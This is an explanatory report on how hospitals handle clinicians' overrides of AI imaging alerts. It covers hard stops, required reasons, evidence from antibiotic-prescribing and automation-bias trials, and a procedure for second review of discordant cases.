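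Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 111 of 194 strict alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 ordinary alerts (13.5%). At the control group's 13.5% rate, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the strict alert stopped roughly 85 more.

According to Penn Medicine, the university's review board stopped the trial early, after six months, because four patients in the strict group had not received a drug when they needed it, although none came to harm. The International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that two patients waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, with delays of up to three days. The trial's measure of success could not have revealed these delays, because it counted every order that a clinician did not repeat as a good outcome, even if the patient needed the drug.

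The trial is the best-known evidence of the risks of hard stops, but its result is not typical of drug alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. It identified only one other study with a worrying result, in which infections after heart surgery rose once an alert was introduced to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics.

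Clinicians could not clear the warfarin alert with a written answer, as they could a required reason. They had to reach a pharmacist. The alert also blocked a treatment, whereas a clinician who overrides an AI critical alert is usually deciding not to treat. A hard stop at signing would instead delay the report. A head CT with a disputed bleed flag may also show a stroke or a skull fracture, which the emergency doctor needs to know about.

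A hospital can require a reason without making the clinician prove it before the patient's care continues. A hard stop on an AI alert is therefore defensible only if any answer releases it within seconds, without a phone call or a colleague's approval. A radiologist who can't decide also needs a way to release her report as preliminary.

### Who can read the answer

In theory, an accountable justification works because colleagues can read it. Brown and colleagues describe it as a small obstacle that slows clinicians down and makes departing from the guideline feel unusual. Clinicians may also worry that a poor reason will damage their reputation. The main reason for trying the approach elsewhere is that it reduced inappropriate antibiotic prescribing. In one of the Chicago pilots, doctors could also copy their justification into the summary that the patient took home, but very few justifications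 seem to have been written for patients.

A written reason also helps with patient care if colleagues can read it. An emergency doctor who reads "AI flag at left temporal lobe: calcium, unchanged since last year's scan" learns that a colleague considered the flag and why she rejected it. This is more useful than a report that doesn't mention the flag.

Imaging software may make this harder. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an organisation that writes standards for health software, published *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) for trial use. The standard is specific to AI results and provides six codes for assessing them: accepted, modified, added (a finding that the AI missed), rejected, unassessed and unable to assess. The record includes who made the assessment and when, and whether a person looked at the result or software merely compared it with the report. This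 last detail matters because an automatic comparison can't distinguish an override from an alert that nobody saw.

Under the standard, the image archive hides rejected results from everyone except users with special access, so that nobody treats a patient on the basis of a wrong finding. A doctor who looks at the scan a week later would therefore normally not see the rejected flag. If the radiologist was wrong to reject it, the doctor misses the one clue that could have alerted them. A hospital that wants colleagues to read the reason for a rejection has to put it in the report.

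The standard also has no field for a reason, and its template doesn't allow additions. A hospital that follows it would have to keep its reason codes in a separate record, linked by the AI result's identifier. IHE has left open whether to grade the severity of a rejection. It expects such grades to interest manufacturers, regulators and hospital quality staff more than radiologists.

Clinicians may resist leaving a record. At the 2026 congress, some radiologists worried that a recorded disagreement with AI could be used against them, as Carey (2026) reports in *ECR*. Where a hospital stores the reason also affects who can obtain it in a lawsuit. Brown and colleagues suggest that justifications could be used to measure individual doctors' performance. That would be a poor use of them in a new scheme, since a radiologist who expects a score has an incentive to pick the safest code rather than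 the true one. Colleagues treating the patient should see the reason for that patient, but few people need to see all of a named clinician's overrides together.

### Whether anyone acts on the answers

Carey's account also covers the pilot of a reject button for AI findings. Peter Mildenberger, a German radiologist, aims to build a feedback protocol into PACS, the software in which radiologists store and view scans, so that they can reject a wrong AI result without switching to another program. Morozov, who described the project at the congress, added that "there should be somebody who will check what's actually rejected". The design is still unproven, and if radiologists can reject a result without giving a reason, the person checking has to work out why they disagreed.

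Hugh Harvey, a British radiologist who advises on the regulation of medical software, told the same session that trends matter more than single cases. He argued that the AI has a problem if every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with it, and that a radiologist who is always the outlier may have a problem herself. The first test is more useful because most radiologists receive too few alerts for a hospital to identify an outlier quickly.

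Harvey also estimated that radiologists who use AI see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of their reports, many of them harmless. At 1,400 scans a month, that would be 70 to 140 cases, compared with about 46 at the rates in the lung-clot study. A hospital that adds a reject button without assigning someone time to review the rejected results will soon have a backlog. Harvey wants manufacturers to accept case reports directly from the radiologist's software, because busy radiologists won't search the documentation for an email address.

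Override counts can identify which alerts to investigate, but rarely what is wrong with them. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large US health system, excluding drug-interaction and allergy warnings. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides, and a panel of more than thirty experts could quickly explain most of those. Staff overrode one alert about unverified home medications 99% of the time because it appeared when physicians opened the list before pharmacists had done their part.

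Overrides of another alert, which flagged patients whose isolation precautions didn't match their infection, rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no fault in the alert's logic, but interviews with clinicians and managers revealed that the hospital had changed its masking policy at about that time. No pick-list would have included that reason. A hospital with an AI alert should expect similar surprises, for instance after it replaces a scanner or begins to scan a different group of patients.

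The recorded answers are also imperfect evidence about the AI. IHE's standard allows a hospital to estimate positive predictive value by counting rejected findings as false alarms, which assumes that the radiologist is always right. IHE cautions that it does not define how to make the assessments reliable. In the lung-clot example above, where 90 of 180 alerts are true, the software's positive predictive value would appear to be 47% instead of 50% if radiologists wrongly rejected 5 true alerts, and 33% if they wrongly rejected 30. The hospital might then blame the software for its radiologists' mistakes.

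In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to name one person responsible for monitoring, track how often the AI and clinicians disagree, assess the clinical impact, and discuss AI errors at their regular learning meetings. The college also wants staff to practise overriding wrong results in a simulation before they encounter them with patients. Reason codes would make the meetings more productive because staff could sort the disagreements by cause before opening any scans.

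### A specimen prompt for a rejected brain-bleed flag

The following prompt is an untested illustration. It would appear when a radiologist signs a head CT report that contradicts an AI flag, and the marked image would open beside it.

> *Illustration*
>
> The AI marked possible bleeding in the left temporal lobe (image 14). You reported no new bleeding. Please look at the marked spot. If you still disagree, choose the main reason:
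>
> 1. Image artefact
> 2. Calcium or a normal structure
> 3. Old damage from surgery or stroke
> 4. Tumour without bleeding
> 5. Bleeding already known and not larger
>
> If none of these fits, write your reason: ________
>
> You can also change your report, or release it as preliminary and ask a colleague to look.
>
> Your answer will appear in the report.

Each code makes a claim that a reviewer could confirm or refute:

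| Code | What the reviewer checks | What a rise in this code might mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Artefact | Whether streaks or blur cross the marked spot | A scanner fault or new scan settings |
| 2. Calcium or normal structure | The density of the spot, and whether an older scan shows it | A weakness to report to the manufacturer |
| 3. Old damage | The operation record or an earlier scan | More patients with previous brain surgery |
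| 4. Tumour | An earlier MRI scan or biopsy result | More cancer patients among those scanned |
| 5. Known bleeding | The earlier report, and the size then and now | Repeat flags on follow-up scans |

The codes come from causes of false alarms in tests of real software. In the study by Seyam and colleagues, codes 1, 3 and 4 would have covered 92 of the 157 false alarms. Calcium, normal anatomy and known bleeds appeared in the Australian audit. A radiologist who chooses code 5 agrees that there is blood, so a hospital should not count the alert as an AI error.

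The list has no default code, because a default would attract the reflexive clicks that the Alabama physicians described. Radiologists need to type an answer only when no code fits, and a hospital should revise the list if they do so often. An undecided radiologist can choose to ask a colleague instead of selecting a code she doesn't believe.

The burden would be modest. At the false-alarm rate that Seyam and colleagues measured, radiologists who rejected every false flag would see the prompt about once in 19 head scans. Reviewers could start with reasons that the patient's images contradict, such as "artefact" for a scan with no streaks or blur near the AI's mark.

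## How having to give a reason changes clinicians' decisions

The sample prompt includes a request for the radiologist to look again before she signs. No published trial appears to have tested whether requiring a reason in this way improves decisions about AI critical alerts. The closest evidence is a large antibiotic trial in which doctors followed a guideline more often when they had to explain departures from it. Experiments with AI advice on other tasks give some idea of whether people who must stop and explain themselves correct bad decisions or abandon good ones.

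### The antibiotic trial

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, flu and bronchitis, although viruses cause most of these illnesses and antibiotics do not work against viruses. In *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013) suspected that many of these doctors already knew the guidelines and that more teaching would therefore change little, so they designed a trial of three measures other than teaching.

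Under accountable justification, a doctor who ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections saw a summary of the guideline and a request to give a reason in her own words. Colleagues could read her reason, or a note that she had given none, in the patient's record, as in the Chicago pilots on opioids and unnecessary tests. She did not need to give a reason if she cancelled the order. Under suggested alternatives, the software listed other treatments. Under peer comparison, doctors received regular emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best 10% of their colleagues. Some of these emails had the subject line "You are not a top performer."

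Persell and colleagues expected the alert to appeal to doctors' concern for their reputation, remind them what their profession considers correct, and make following the guideline the option that takes no effort, because only prescribing requires an explanation.

Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, randomised 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to none, some or all of the measures for 18 months. They counted how often clinicians prescribed an antibiotic at visits for these infections:

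| | Start | Month 18 | Change (points) | Change beyond control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | −11.0 | |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −18.1 | −7.0 |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −16.0 | −5.0 |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −16.3 | −5.2 |

Asking for a reason prevented about seven unnecessary prescriptions per 100 visits (confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). If the justification practices had improved only as much as the control practices, their rate of unnecessary prescribing would have ended at about 12% instead of 5%. Unnecessary prescribing also fell more with peer comparison than in the control group, but the effect of suggested alternatives could be due to chance.

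The control practices received only a short course on the guidelines, yet their rate fell by 11 points, about 60% of the fall in the justification practices. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that rejections of lung-clot alerts also fell steeply in the first two years after the software arrived, although no rule required a reason. A hospital that introduced alerts and required reasons at the same time, then compared the first year with the second, would credit the requirement with a fall that might have happened anyway.

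A smaller pilot in one Chicago clinic shows how such a comparison can mislead. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes 28 clinicians whose prescribing for these infections fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% within a year, whichever measures they received. Among ten colleagues who did not take part, it fell only from 35.3% to 28.6%. The researchers suspected that the participants improved because they knew someone was watching them or picked up habits from one another.

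The review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports an odds ratio of 0.98 for the pilot, almost exactly no effect. But the confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 2.29, so the pilot could have missed a benefit as large as the main trial's.

### After the prompts stopped

The researchers followed the practices for a year after switching the measures off. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, from an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reports the prescribing rates:

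| | When the measures ended | One year later | Gap to control at the end | Gap one year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | | |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 points | 5.5 points |

The starting rates differ slightly from the trial's final ones, but the justification group lost four-fifths of its advantage within a year, and only the peer comparison group still did significantly better than the control group. The researchers suggest that clinicians may soon have noticed the prompts were gone, while doctors who had received the peer comparison emails may have come to see careful prescribing as part of who they were.

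A hospital that wants the benefit of required reasons will therefore probably have to keep asking for them. It can't easily copy peer comparison, because a low rate of rejecting alerts, unlike a low rate of unnecessary prescribing, is not a sign of good practice.

### Why an AI alert is a harder case

The antibiotic guideline was nearly always right when the prompt appeared, because the researchers had chosen diagnoses for which antibiotics are inappropriate and suppressed the prompt for patients whose other illnesses might justify them. They could therefore count almost every cancelled prescription as an improvement. Clinicians who reject an AI critical alert, however, are usually right, so a fall in rejections could be good or bad.

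The antibiotic prompt also encouraged doctors to treat less, which was fairly safe. In the Chicago pilot, the researchers looked for patients who had not received an antibiotic and returned with a bacterial infection. They judged that an earlier antibiotic might have helped eight of them, none of whom died or had a prolonged hospital stay. By contrast, when a radiologist withdraws her rejection of a clot alert, the patient usually gets blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding in someone who never had a clot.

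The doctors' motives differ too. Persell and colleagues thought that pressure doctors felt from patients was a central cause of unnecessary prescribing, and a doctor who has to justify giving in may find it easier to refuse. But a radiologist who sees blur from breathing where the software marked a clot is not giving in to anyone. Concern for her reputation can at most make her look again, which helps only if she missed something in the image.

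A radiologist would see the prompt rarely. In the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, roughly 940 rejected clot alerts were spread over five years and as many as 389 radiologists, or only a few each. Clinicians are unlikely to tire of a prompt this rare, but they are also unlikely to form a habit from it.

### How selective the changes of mind must be

Northwell's reviewers sided with the radiologist in 85.6% of the cases where only the AI had reported a clot. At that rate, about 154 of every 180 rejected flags are false and 26 are correct. If having to give a reason made radiologists reverse some of these rejections, but equally often for false and correct flags, about six patients would receive blood thinners for a clot they don't have for every patient treated for a real one (154 ÷ 26 = 5.9).

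The prompt does more good than harm if:

benefit of treating one missed clot ÷ harm of treating one patient without a clot > false flags reversed ÷ correct flags reversed

When radiologists reverse the two kinds of flag equally often, the benefit must be about six times the harm. The required ratio falls quickly if they are selective:

| Effect of the prompt | Correct flags reversed (of 26) | False flags reversed (of 154) | Benefit must exceed harm by a factor of |
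|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 13 | 77 | 5.9 |
| Some selection | 13 | 26 | 2.0 |
| Strong selection | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |

Whether lung clots meet the first threshold depends on which clots radiologists miss. Suppose, for illustration, that blood thinners cause a serious bleed in 2 of every 100 patients who take them needlessly, and that a serious bleed is as bad as a death. At the death rates quoted earlier (over 30% untreated, under 10% treated), treatment prevents at least 20 deaths per 100 patients. The ratio would then be at least 10, and even indiscriminate reversals would do more good than harm.

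But many of the clots that radiologists miss are in the smallest branches of the arteries, and treating those probably prevents far fewer deaths. If treatment prevented only 2 deaths per 100 patients treated, the ratio would be 1, and reversing all 180 rejections would prevent about half a death and cause about three serious bleeds.

Reversing overrides indiscriminately also causes more needless treatment for each patient helped when clinicians' overrides are more often correct. In the invented example, only 5 of the 95 overrides were wrong, so 18 patients would be treated needlessly for each one helped. Requiring a reason can therefore help most where clinicians reject many correct alerts.

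The harm is smaller if a change of mind leads to another check rather than straight to treatment. A radiologist who has second thoughts can ask a colleague or recommend a further test. Laboratory studies of AI advice usually count a clinician as misled if she follows a wrong diagnosis, but Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that in practice wrong advice may still prompt a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient. The specimen prompt's option of asking a colleague matters for the same reason.

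### Whether people change the right decisions

One face-matching experiment closely resembles the situation of a radiologist who gets a prompt when signing a report. In one version of the task in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026), participants saw the AI's advice only after giving their own answer, and only if the two conflicted. They changed their answer 59% of the time when the AI was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong.

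If radiologists were equally selective, they would reverse about 15 of the 26 correct clot flags and 25 of the 154 false ones. For this to help patients overall, the benefit of treatment would need to be less than twice the harm. This is the most encouraging result for a prompt at signing, but the experiment tested face matching rather than scan reading, and participants did not have to give reasons. Late, selective advice did not significantly improve their overall performance. They were less likely to follow the AI's advice than people who saw it from the start, whether it was right or wrong.

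Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make people think before they can accept a machine's answer, for instance by making them wait or commit to their own judgement first. *To Trust or to Think* (Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs in a study of 199 people. People using them followed wrong AI advice less often than people who only saw an explanation alongside it. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), they also followed correct advice less often and did no better than people without AI. People who enjoy mental effort benefited most.

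Other results are weaker. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), asking people to reflect on their confidence did not significantly change how often they followed right or wrong advice. Telling clinicians to think again may therefore achieve little, whereas a prompt that opens the image at the marked spot at least gives them something to examine.

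Having doctors record their own judgement first doesn't seem to help them notice that an AI system is failing. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), 48 physicians made diagnoses while the AI's reliability declined. Half gave their own answer before they saw the AI's recommendation. Afterwards, only three physicians in each half reported noticing the decline. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the share rose only to 37.5%.

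The physicians who answered first also grew less confident in their own answers as the session went on, although those answers were no less accurate. An unreliable AI may have made them doubt sound judgements. If a prompt does the same to radiologists after a scanner change or a software update, they will reverse correct rejections of alerts when the alerts are least reliable.

### Reasons for rejecting only, or for accepting as well

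Requiring a reason only for overrides adds work to rejecting an alert, which is often already more work than accepting it. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule harmless although an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may undergo unnecessary and potentially harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify forgoing a biopsy. Some clinicians also fear the legal consequences of a recorded disagreement with AI, according to *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025). A required reason adds to these pressures.

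Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured the effect of requiring extra work for only one of two possible answers. They showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure presented as the AI's reading of the table, and asked them to mark the figure as correct or incorrect. Half of the workers only had to click, while the other half had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect.

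The workers who had to type a number rejected fewer figures. They accepted more of the wrong ones, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other workers, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites only the increase in wrong figures accepted. The drop in right figures rejected matters as much for a hospital, because a rule that applied only to overrides would probably reduce both wrongful and rightful rejections of alerts. Giving a reason is a different task from typing a number, however, so its effect may differ.

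The workers' attitudes mattered more than their age or sex. Those who distrusted AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate, though they had an advantage because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. A bonus for the best performers made no consistent difference. Requiring reasons only for overrides puts most of the extra work on sceptics, the more accurate group in this experiment. Clinical alerts for lung clots are mostly right, so distrust would do more harm there.

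Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested a rule requiring people to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected an AI suggestion. In a data science course at an American university, 129 students each accepted or rejected eight AI suggestions for improving a short proposal. The researchers had designed four of the suggestions to be sound and four to be flawed, for example by citing invented research. Half of the students had to write a brief reason for every decision.

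Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, against 65% among the others. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, against 81%, a difference that could be chance. The rule therefore reduced wrongful acceptance without increasing wrongful rejection, which none of the one-sided or forcing designs achieved:

| Experiment | Design | Wrong AI output accepted | Correct AI output rejected |
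|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Extra work for rejecting only | More often | Less often |
| Tao and colleagues | A reason for every decision | 41%, against 65% without reasons | 14%, against 19% (could be chance) |
| Gajos | Cognitive forcing | Less often | More often |
| Kokje and colleagues | Advice shown late, only on conflict | Less often | More often |

Most of the students' reasons were uninformative. Those who accepted flawed suggestions wrote things like "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", and some gave the same reason, "Not really necessary", for several rejections. Ten of the 64 students who had to give reasons still accepted all eight suggestions. The improvement may have come from pausing rather than from writing a reason, but the experiment could not separate the two. Either way, a hospital can't tell from the quality of the reasons whether the prompt works.

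Students who rejected a suggestion because of faulty logic usually identified the mistake, but those who rejected one that was merely wrong for their project often wrote only that it was unnecessary. Image alerts, which mark a spot to check, are more like the suggestions with faulty logic than sepsis scores are.

Unlike a one-sided rule, a two-sided rule would make clinicians give reasons for the alerts they accept, including the false ones. At 1,400 lung scans a month and the rates in the lung-clot study, they would have to explain all 150 or so alerts instead of only the 24 they reject. Among students who did not simply accept everything, those who gave reasons took about 22 seconds longer per suggestion, which would add up to less than an hour a month for a whole department. The greater risk is that radiologists will start giving reasons without thinking, because most accepted alerts mark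 obvious clots.

The right rule for a hospital depends on whether its clinicians more often reject correct AI advice or follow wrong advice. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, cite controlled studies in which clinicians more often rejected correct advice, and this error had worse consequences. They add that novices tend to rely on AI too much and experts may rely on it too little. Requiring reasons only for overrides may therefore suit a department of experienced specialists who dismiss real clots, but it would push trainees further towards accepting whatever the software flags.

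For image alerts, a reasonable compromise is to make accepting and rejecting equally quick. A radiologist who rejects a clot alert would pick a reason from a short list, and one who accepts it would name the vessel that contains the clot, which a careful report would state anyway. Nobody has tested this arrangement, but it removes the incentive to accept an alert just to save time.

### Why one hospital can't settle the question

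A hospital that gave the prompt to half its radiologists would see too few wrongful rejections to measure the prompt's effect. If radiologists at a busy hospital reject 24 clot alerts a month and about one in seven of those alerts is correct, the hospital would see some 40 wrongful rejections a year, or 20 in each group. If the prompt led radiologists to reverse a quarter of theirs, the hospital would be comparing 20 missed clots with 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

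Trials with test cases avoid this problem because the researchers choose how many alerts are wrong. A recent trial by Sheikh and Alizai randomised 72 physicians who judged six written cases with advice from a chatbot. However, it tested a behavioural nudge to reduce automation bias, not a requirement to give a reason. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* is a registered experiment on what happens when people are accountable for an AI system's errors. It runs until December 2027 and concerns forecasts of product demand.

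A group of hospitals could run a better study using scans they already have. They could collect past cases for which experts have established the correct diagnosis, including many with the kinds of alerts that radiologists tend to reject. They could then randomly assign radiologists to read the cases with no prompt for a reason, a prompt only when they reject an alert, or a prompt for every decision. Counting missed real clots and accepted false clots separately would give the two numbers needed for the break-even calculation.

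## Setting up second review of overridden imaging alerts

A prompt can at most lead the first radiologist to correct herself, whereas second review brings in a colleague. A hospital that wants to set it up needs a procedure for eight steps:

1. Extract the radiologist's conclusion from the signed report.
2. Compare it with the AI output.
3. Send discordant cases to a reviewer.
4. Have the reviewer adjudicate.
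5. Return the case to the first radiologist if the reviewer sides with the AI.
6. Correct the report with an addendum.
7. Tell the treating doctor.
8. Log the result, including the cases in which the first radiologist was right.

### The ED-X programme

The ED-X programme, which ran from December 2019 to March 2020, did most of this by hand. The department already used AI that flagged lung clots through a pop-up on the radiologist's desktop. Hasan, Molavi and colleagues (2020) report in *Implementation of Quality Assurance for CTA PE Interpretation Utilizing Artificial Intelligence Monitoring* that radiologists had overlooked a few of these pop-ups and at least one discordant result had gone unnoticed for more than two weeks. The team had also run the software on 912 scans from a two-month period and found 20 missed clots.

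Administrators of the image archive, who did not need to interpret scans, compared every AI alert with the radiologist's report and emailed a small group of reviewing radiologists the cases where the two disagreed. A reviewer who suspected a clot sent the scan back to the original radiologist. If the original radiologist agreed, she added an addendum to the report and told the treating doctor if necessary.

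| | Scans |
|---|---|
| AI alert | 335 |
| Radiologist also reported a clot | 220 |
| Radiologist reported no clot | 115 |
| – of these, clot confirmed on second review | 18 |
| – of these, no clot | 97 |

The reviewers checked about one case a day and found a missed clot in roughly one of every six. The team told the treating doctors about all 18 missed clots within 12 hours. Seventeen of the patients then received blood thinners, and the team lost contact with the other.

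In 13 of the 18 cases, the radiologist had not seen the notification. In the other five, it did not arrive or arrived after she had finished reading. By this account, no radiologist had considered a correct alert and rejected it. But Hasan and colleagues do not explain how they established the causes, and a radiologist who has missed a clot may find it easier to say she never saw the alert than to say she dismissed it.

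A box asking for a reason when a radiologist dismisses an alert would not have appeared for any of the 18 missed clots. A prompt shown when the radiologist signs the report could have appeared for the 13 clots whose alerts went unseen, and perhaps for some of the other five if the AI result was ready and only the notification had failed. It would also have appeared for as many as 97 false alerts, or about five for every missed clot.

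These proportions may differ in other departments. Pop-ups are easy to overlook, so a department whose software puts alerts in the reading queue would probably have fewer unseen alerts and a larger share of deliberate overrides.

### Extracting the conclusion from the report

A required yes-or-no field is the simplest way to capture the radiologist's conclusion. Northwell checks this field against the report's text. Without such a field, a hospital needs software to interpret free text, and vague wording easily causes errors.

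Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, used rule-based language software to compare 25,104 chest X-ray reports from two Dutch hospitals with an AI's findings. The software flagged discrepancies in 21% of the reports, but nearly all were irrelevant or false. Some arose because the radiologist had written something like "known extensive disease" instead of listing each finding.

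Language models handle varied wording better, but their measured accuracy depends heavily on which reports the researchers check. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on head CT reports from 37 US practices. In a random sample of 200 cases, the model was right every time it reported a bleed and 98.8% of the time it reported none.

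In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results from nine models, the smallest of which did no better than chance. They gave the models only the impression, the short conclusion at the end of a report, and mainly checked cases where most of the models disagreed with the bleed-detection software. Two radiologists read 1,726 impressions and judged 14% too ambiguous or incomplete to classify, such as "no change", which can't be interpreted without the previous report.

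The second result matters more to reviewers, because misread reports add false discordances to their queue. Newer models probably read reports better, but no model can extract a conclusion that the radiologist didn't write down.

Some extraction errors also hide missed diagnoses. The language models that Flanders and colleagues tested often mistook scalp swelling for bleeding inside the skull. Suppose a patient has both after a fall, and the radiologist reports only the swelling. If the AI flags the bleed and the language model misreads the report as positive, the AI and the radiologist appear to agree, and nobody does a second review. A hospital should test its prompt on its own reports, including some that mention nearby injuries such as scalp swelling.

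Flanders and colleagues recommend a majority vote among several models, because the bleed software agreed with the vote more closely than with a single model. The evidence is indirect, since the bleed software also makes mistakes.

The effect of extraction errors depends on which discordances the hospital reviews. Take 1,400 lung scans a month, at the rates in the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, and suppose that the software misreads 1% of reports:

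| Type of discordance | Real cases a month | Agreeing reports that could be misread | False cases added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI found a clot | 24 | 125 | about 1 |
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 22 | 1,230 | about 12 |

A hospital that reviews only the first type can manage with imperfect extraction. If it also reviews the second type, someone should read the report before a radiologist opens the scan.

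Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and Sankaran (2026), in *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, found that a model's uncertainty helped identify extraction errors in heart CT reports, but not patients whose CT result conflicted with a later, more invasive test of their arteries. So a hospital can use uncertainty to decide which reports a person should read, but not to guess whether the AI or the radiologist was right.

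### Choosing the cases to send

Under the broadest rule, used in the ED-X programme, a reviewer sees every scan with an AI alert and a negative report. *Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a narrower rule for alerts about brain bleeds, lung clots and neck fractures. The software emailed the quality team only if the report was negative, the AI rated a positive finding as highly probable, and the radiologist had not viewed the AI output. Of the positive AI results, 0.4% met all three conditions, and more than half of those were missed diagnoses.

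That rule is efficient, but it excludes every override a clinician made after considering the alert, so a hospital that wants to check overrides has to use the broader rule. If the hospital is short-staffed, reviewers can start with the unviewed alerts, which are more likely to be correct, and look at the dismissed ones later the same day.

A quick first look can also leave hospitals with fewer cases to review. In the Dutch study, a radiologist who worked for the software's manufacturer checked all 5,289 discrepancies in less than five hours, at about three seconds each, and passed 47 to the hospitals. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35. They rejected seven because the finding was not clearly there, three because it was old and unchanged, and two because it was clinically unimportant. The manufacturer's radiologist could not see earlier scans, which would have shown that the three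 old findings were unchanged.

Nobody re-examined the 5,242 cases that the reviewer dismissed, so the study can't show how many real errors a three-second look misses. The method also suits X-rays better than CT, where a reviewer may have to scroll through hundreds of images.

### What the reviewer should know

A second radiologist who simply re-reads the scan may repeat the first one's mistake. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, AI software flagged 24 brain bleeds that one radiologist had missed. A second radiologist also missed eight of them. The reviewer therefore needs to know where the AI found something, but knowing this also makes it hard to judge the scan without bias.

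The best evidence on whether a first reader's decision biases the second comes from breast screening in England, where two people read every mammogram. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used data on 1.1 million women to compare centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second with centres that showed it. Among women at their first screening whom the first reader had recalled for more tests, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time when the decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. When the first reader had not recalled the woman, seeing the decision made no difference. The comparison was not randomised, and first readers at the blinded centres also recalled fewer women, so the centres may have differed in other ways.

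This suggests that a reviewer who sees a positive finding is somewhat more likely to agree with it, regardless of its source. But if she knows the finding came from the AI, she may expect it to be wrong and examine it less carefully, since most alerts that radiologists reject are false.

To hide the source of each finding from the reviewer, the queue has to include scans on which only the radiologist found something and scans on which both the radiologist and the AI did, along with the overridden alerts. If every scan has an AI alert and a negative report, the reviewer can work out the source even when the AI's label has been removed from the mark. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, a company announcement from November 2026, describes panels of radiologists who reviewed such a mixture without knowing the source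 of each finding.

Mixing cases requires reviewers to read many scans that need no correction. It makes more sense for a periodic audit that compares the AI with the radiologists than for urgent review, where the reviewer mainly has to decide quickly whether the patient has a clot.

*The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains that hindsight leads reviewers who know the outcome to overestimate how likely the correct diagnosis was at the time. Review within hours largely avoids this, since nobody knows the outcome yet. But an AI mark may have a similar effect, because a faint grey spot looks more obvious with a circle around it.

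Reviewers can reduce the problem by deciding whether the finding is there before judging whether the first radiologist should have seen it. *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging* took this approach. A radiologist reassessed old scans without knowing which patients had cancer, then learned the diagnosis and the tumour's location and judged whether each miss was understandable. The researchers also separated perceptual errors, in which a radiologist does not see the abnormality, from cognitive errors, in which the radiologist sees it but misinterprets it. Requiring a reason for an override could at most prevent cognitive errors, unless the prompt also shows the radiologist the spot the AI marked.

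Northwell had specialist chest radiologists settle disagreements about lung clots, according to Respiratory Therapy. Specialists are a sensible choice for clots in the smallest lung arteries, where general radiologists are most likely to disagree, but they are rarely available at night. The radiologist on duty could review urgent cases and refer doubtful ones to a specialist in the morning, without delaying the call to the treating doctor.

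### Returning the case and correcting the report

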